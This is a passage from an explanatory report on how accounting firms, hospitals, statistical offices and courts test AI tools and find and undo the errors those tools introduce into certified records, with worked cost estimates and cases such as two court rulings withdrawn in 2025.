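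Whole accounting tasks have remained much harder. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks at ten fictional companies. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria that expert accountants had written. Each model attempted every task eight times. The share of tasks a model got completely right at least once never exceeded 21.5%, and the share it got completely right all eight times never exceeded 2.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

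A firm that runs each test case only once before certification may record a pass on a task that the tool would fail the next day, so it should run each case several times.

A long task is hard to get entirely right because every step has to be right. The tasks had about 14 criteria on average. A tool that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole task right only about half the time (0.95^14 = 0.49). A later step can also undo an earlier one. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how a model might find a discrepancy early on, then omit or contradict it in the final entry.

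The APEX tasks do not show whether current models still make errors over a year, because each company's accounts stay fixed at one month-end. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) comes closer, describing a run in which GPT-5.4 managed a simulated company's finances for 26 months without once closing the books. In 15 of those months, the model looked up no information. The next month, it reported the previous month's cash balance of $37.4 million as the current one, when the true balance was $34.4 million. This is one run of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, in a job much broader than bookkeeping, but it is the same kind of failure, because the model relied on an old figure instead of checking it.

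Checking a model's totals as it works can improve them while making the model worse at noticing other problems. In *FinBalance* (2026), an ordinary accounting program compared each model's balance sheet with the correct one and reported the differences back to the model. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at flagging inconsistencies in the source documents. Someone who saw only the improved totals would not have known that these models were missing more inconsistencies.

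A company can test for errors that build up by running the tool on last year's books, one month after another, and comparing the balances with those its accountants reached. Since it already has the accountants' balances, it would pay only for the model and perhaps a few days of an accountant's time to examine the differences. In Mercor's test, computing cost about $32 per task for Claude Fable 5 and about $5 for Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta. If each monthly close took 16 such tasks, a full year would cost about $6,100 with Claude Fable 5 and $960 with Muse Spark 1.1.

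In live use, the company can compare the books with the bank statement before the next month begins, and have a person approve any entry made only to remove a difference between them. These checks take little work but catch only some errors. If the tool records a flight as office rent, the balance in the books still matches the bank statement, and an accountant will find the mistake only by looking at individual transactions.

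### When people check less

An institution tests a tool on the assumption that people will use it in a certain way. But a physician who compares every medicine with the transcript in the first month may be skimming by the sixth. *One note in three* reports that participants in a workshop run by the UK's medicines regulator warned of a risk that clinicians will check less as a product proves reliable. Nobody seems to have followed the same physicians for long enough to measure this.

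Hospitals also have little to compare themselves with. Taylor Anderson, a physician who studies AI scribes in Oregon, told Federal Practitioner that research had not examined the edited notes that enter patients' charts. Studies of raw drafts cannot detect a decline in clinicians' checking, because the drafts may be as good as before.

The way people use a tool can change in other ways. Staff on a children's ward may start using a scribe approved for adult clinics, or an auditor may rewrite a prompt that the firm had tested. Checking usage logs can catch both with little effort. Some changes help, as when physicians learn to say their findings aloud so that the scribe can record them.

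*One note in three* reports that NHS England requires organisations that adopt scribes to obtain the supplier's error rate and to keep auditing their own clinical records. An audit can detect weaker checking only if it includes signed notes. This adds little cost if a physician is already comparing drafts with recordings, since checking the signed version too might take two or three more minutes per note. For 200 notes, that is up to ten hours, or $1,500 at $150 an hour. The audit would also show how many of the draft errors the signers had removed. Planted errors can measure the same thing with less listening, but they take up the time of every physician who reviews them.

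### Working out what changed

A hospital that tracks three error rates can often tell why its notes are getting worse:

| Cause | Drafts from fixed recordings | Drafts from current visits | Signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad update | More errors | More errors | More errors |
| New kinds of input | No change | More errors | More errors |
| Less checking | No change | No change | More errors |

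Telling these causes apart matters because a bad update calls for a complaint to the supplier, while careless reading calls for more training for physicians. The pattern is less clear when two things change at once, such as when the supplier releases an update in the same month that the hospital opens a children's clinic. The table also leaves out errors that build up over many steps. Those can be present from the first day, so the institution has to look for them with a longer test instead of waiting for a rate to rise.

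### What audit firms measure

None of the six large audit firms in the FRC's 2025 review monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits, so any of them could have had these problems without knowing. Counting how many teams use a tool does not reveal them, because a widely used tool can still make audits worse.

The guidance that followed in March 2026 advises firms to monitor tools after release. But the FRC leaves the nature and extent of such safeguards to professional judgement, so a firm can decide how much to measure. The FRC does not appear to have published a follow-up review of whether the six firms have started measuring.

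A tool's effect on audit quality is hard to measure, since a bad audit may come to light only when the company collapses, if at all. A firm could still have experienced auditors redo a random sample of the tool's work without seeing its output. If the tool reads contracts, redoing 300 a year at an hour each would take 300 hours, which a large firm can easily spare. That would measure how often the tool misreads a contract, but not whether auditors skip other work because they trust it. To learn that, the firm would have to compare whole audits done with and without the tool, which would take far more work.

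## Can a certified error be found and undone?

Signers miss errors and tools can get worse after testing, so even careful institutions will certify some wrong records. How strict certification needs to be therefore depends partly on how easily someone can undo a mistake. A statistical office can replace a slightly wrong employment figure the next month, but a surgeon cannot take back a drug given to a patient because the chart wrongly listed no allergies.

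To undo an error, someone has to notice it, and whoever controls the record has to accept that it is wrong and issue a correction. The people who relied on the old version then have to hear about the correction and reverse what they did. Official statistics, company accounts, medicine and the courts all have procedures for issuing a correction, but they do much less to make sure people hear about it and act on it.

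### Revisions and error notices

Statistical offices expect to revise their figures. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, describes three kinds of revision in its *Data revision policy*. Routine revisions add information that reached the office late. Major revisions are large planned changes, which the office announces in advance. Unscheduled revisions often follow the discovery of an error. Users who see figures change regularly are less likely to treat a correction as a scandal, which probably makes it easier for an office to admit a mistake.

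Statistics New Zealand's *Error notification for Household Income and Living Survey (HILS) data* (2026) describes an unscheduled correction. The office had made mistakes in collecting and processing data on people's highest qualifications, which affected its household income statistics, including its child poverty figures. It looked for the causes, corrected and rechecked the data, and wrote to its customers and stakeholders. The notice also covered data prepared for individual customers. The office should know who those customers are, but it has no list of people who copied a number from a public table.

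### A wrong diesel price in Finland

On October 9, 2026, Finland's statistical office corrected several cost indices, each of which tracks the cost of running one kind of business. Statistics Finland's *Data of cost indices have been corrected retrospectively* traces the error to the diesel prices used for April to August. The error affected indices for road haulage, buses, waste transport, earth moving, civil engineering and forestry machines. There is no report that AI was involved, but a wrong figure from an AI tool could spread in the same way.

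Many contracts adjust a price using an index like these. Suppose a city owes a bus company €500,000 a month under such a contract, and the error made its payments 2% too high for five months, so it overpaid by €50,000. The bus company may already have passed some of that money on to subcontractors, whose own contracts may use the same index. If the contract does not specify whether the first published figure or the corrected one counts, the city and the company have to negotiate or go to court.

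Statistics Finland has corrected its database and apologised, but it leaves the parties to work out the effects under their own contracts. It has little choice, because it does not know who signed which contracts. Some payments based on the old figure may stay wrong for months or permanently. Companies could avoid much of this trouble by stating in their contracts what happens if Statistics Finland revises the index.

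The office detected the error only in October. Other market prices were changing at the time, which made the wrong diesel price harder to spot. The office is now looking for more checks that would catch wrong data before publication.

### Restating a company's accounts

Company accounts have stricter rules on disclosing errors. When a US-listed company concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts because of an error, it must announce this within four business days. It then files restated accounts, and the auditor reports on them. If the company refuses to tell investors, its auditor may have to notify regulators and anyone the auditor knows to be relying on the audit report. The original filing normally stays in the regulator's public database, so anyone can compare the two versions. For less serious errors, a company can often correct last year's figures in its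 next report, where a reader could easily miss the change.

A restatement does not reverse the trades that investors made before it. Someone who bought shares at an inflated price usually has to sue to get any money back. Executives' bonuses are an exception, because US listed companies must recover any excess bonus payments from the previous three years that the error caused. This gives executives a reason to prevent errors, but also to argue that a mistake does not count as an error.

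That argument could often succeed for an AI estimate. The bank that set aside $8 million for bad loans turned out to need $12 million. If its estimate was reasonable given what it knew at the time, accounting rules treat the extra $4 million as a change in estimate, so the bank adds it to this year's costs and leaves last year's accounts unchanged. The bank has made an error only if it overlooked or misused information it had, for example because the model dropped a batch of overdue loans. An auditor can tell the difference only if the bank has kept the model's inputs.

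### One wrong diagnosis in five places

A physician who finds a mistake in a signed note normally attaches a signed and dated correction, called an addendum, and leaves the original readable. This works well for someone who opens the note, but many people and programs use information copied from it and never receive the addendum.

Suppose an AI scribe writes that a patient has diabetes, as one draft at UC Davis wrongly did, and the physician signs the note.

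1. **The problem list.** The physician accepts a suggestion to add diabetes to the list of the patient's conditions, which other clinicians often read first.
2. **The bill.** The clinic puts a code for diabetes on its claim to the insurer.
3. **The registry.** The hospital's list of diabetes patients picks up the diagnosis. The patient starts getting reminders about eye examinations and counts in the hospital's diabetes statistics.
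4. **The summary.** A year later, an AI tool summarises the chart for a new doctor and includes "history of type 2 diabetes".

The new doctor may look for confirmation and find it in the problem list, the bill and the registry. All three come from one sentence that nobody said during the visit, though they look like separate sources.

John Lee, an emergency physician and consultant, described most of this chain at an April 2026 National Academies workshop on Social Security disability evaluations, in which medical records help determine whether someone receives benefits. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, he calls the result "laundered history" because the next AI summary treats the error as confirmed.

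After the note is corrected, someone still has to edit the problem list, send the insurer a new claim, take the patient off the registry and replace the summary. If each of the five corrections has an 80% chance of happening, independently of the others, all five will happen only about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). Any uncorrected copy can also reintroduce the error, for instance when the next summary draws on the old problem list.

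A blood test can reveal that a recorded diagnosis of diabetes is wrong, but no test can refute a false entry about what a patient's mother died of. A wrong instruction can do harm before anyone checks it. At the same workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. They decided to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." If a physician signed that line, another clinician might renew the prescription.

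An omission leaves no false sentence to search for, and if the record doesn't mention weight loss, a later doctor will probably assume there was none.

### What researchers have measured

In a February editorial in *JMIR Medical Informatics*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) asked whether studies of AI scribes measure what matters. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, replied by letter in August and largely agreed. They also want researchers to follow an error from the visit through the signed note to later notes, referrals, orders, registries and AI summaries. Researchers would record whether the information was still correct when someone reused it, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it affected care.

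The letter draws on measurements of errors in AI-written notes, including the UC Davis study and the Veterans' comparison of 11 scribes. Its claim that small errors can compound after signing is an argument, as is Lee's chain, and neither includes a figure for how often an AI scribe's error reaches a registry or changes a treatment. The argument is plausible because clinicians were copying old text into new notes, mistakes included, long before AI scribes. But some errors must also disappear when a later doctor asks the patient again, so we can't assume that every false diagnosis spreads.

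A hospital that keeps its recordings could check whether certified errors can be found and undone. Physicians could compare 1,000 notes signed a year ago with the recordings, which would take about 170 hours at ten minutes each. If 30 notes contained a serious error, staff could spend an hour on each, looking for copies of the error elsewhere in the chart and for any treatment based on it. The total of about 200 hours is modest for a large hospital, and the hospital would have a measured result instead of a guess. It would also have to correct any errors it found.

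### Patients who read their own notes

Patients can catch errors that later clinicians have no way to recognise. The largest study, *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), predates AI scribes. It surveyed 136,815 patients and received 29,656 responses. About one in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of those who did thought it was serious. The mistakes patients considered very serious most often involved diagnoses, medical history, medicines, examinations or test results. Some patients found notes that belonged to someone else.

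Only 22% of the patients responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate the rate. A smaller survey, *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, found that 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) had identified errors. According to the paper, some of these reports may reflect a disagreement between patient and physician. But patients can also overlook errors, especially in technical passages.

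These figures show how often patients notice errors, but getting an error corrected takes more effort than noticing it. Under US privacy rules, a patient can ask for a change, and the provider normally has 60 days to respond. It can refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete. If it agrees, it must make reasonable efforts to tell anyone the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might harm the patient by relying on it. However, the provider may not know where the information went, and the patient is even less likely to know.

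### Two court rulings withdrawn in 2025

Courts found their AI-related errors much faster, because the losing side had a reason to read the ruling closely. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company wrote to him on July 22 to point out errors in the opinion. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. According to the letter, the opinion also attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made.

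Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, but lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit had already cited it to support their case. After their opponents pointed out some of the errors, the lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. The opinion had begun to influence another case within about three weeks, though a citation in a public filing is easy to find. Neals issued a new opinion on August 19 and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit.

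On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted phrases that were not in the law, and cited statements from four people who did not appear in the court record. The state pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, also dated July 20, and refused to put the original back on the docket, the court's public list of filings.

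The corrected order still cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). A local news site had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. In October 2026, a federal appeals court cancelled Judge Wingate's later order blocking the law and gave the case to another judge. Its reasons were these fabrications and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, and it did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original order to a motion, because they could not have read it otherwise.

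### What the judges told the Senate

Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October 2025. In his letter to Wingate, he objected to the judge's description of the mistakes as "clerical" and asked why the new order was not marked as corrected (Grassley, 2025).

Both judges replied that someone had posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. Neals (2025) said a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Each said he had removed the faulty ruling so that nobody, including people without a lawyer, would cite it in a future case.

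That is a good reason to mark a ruling as withdrawn but not to hide it, because anyone who has already cited the ruling needs to see what was wrong with it. Scientific journals handle this better, since they usually keep a retracted paper online with a prominent notice. Wingate wrote that no policy required him to mark a corrected opinion. In the letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) complained that Neals's new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals replied by quoting a footnote that did, but it refers only to a "preliminary draft opinion" and mentions no errors.

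Neals has since put his ban on AI drafting and research into writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases takes little effort and exposes invented ones, because staff will find nothing to print. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) had already sent all federal courts interim guidance on July 31, recommending that users verify all AI output and consider disclosing its use.

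These measures should prevent some errors, but they do little to help people who have relied on a withdrawn ruling. Some judges also have no policy on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 responses. Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reports that about a third of the respondents allowed AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter had no official policy.

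### Where correction is weakest

| | Who is likely to notice? | Who must hear about it? | Can anyone trace the copies? | Does the old version stay visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Official statistics** | The office, often when it checks later data | The public, through a notice | Only those sent to known customers | Sometimes, in archived releases |
| **Company accounts** | The company, its auditor or a regulator | Investors, through a public filing | Mostly no | Yes |
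| **Clinical notes** | The patient or a later clinician, often by chance | People the patient names, and others the provider knows may rely on it | Partly within one hospital, poorly outside it | Yes, but the copies may not show the correction |
| **Court rulings** | The losing side | The parties, through the docket | Usually, where another filing cites the ruling | Not in the two 2025 cases |

Of the four kinds of record, clinical notes are the one where errors are hardest to find and undo. An opposing party reads a court ruling within days, and company accounts are audited again every year. A false diagnosis may go unnoticed until a patient happens to ask for the chart, as with the mother who found a history of breast cancer that she had never had. By then, the diagnosis may be in several systems run by different organisations, and a correction in one may not reach the others.

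The gap is easiest to close for court rulings. Judges could leave a withdrawn ruling on the docket, mark every page as withdrawn and attach a short list of the errors, which would take a clerk a few minutes.

Hospitals need software that links each entry on a problem list to the note it came from, so that an addendum to the note could trigger an alert about every entry that depended on it. AI summaries could carry the same links, so that a doctor would see one source for the diabetes diagnosis instead of three. This would work well within a single hospital's system, but insurers and other hospitals would also have to accept the corrections, and arranging that would be much slower.

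In the meantime, physicians could be strictest when checking the parts of a draft that other systems are likely to copy, mainly new diagnoses, allergies and medication changes. If four of a physician's twenty daily notes contain such an entry, and each entry takes a minute to check against the transcript, this adds four minutes of work a day.
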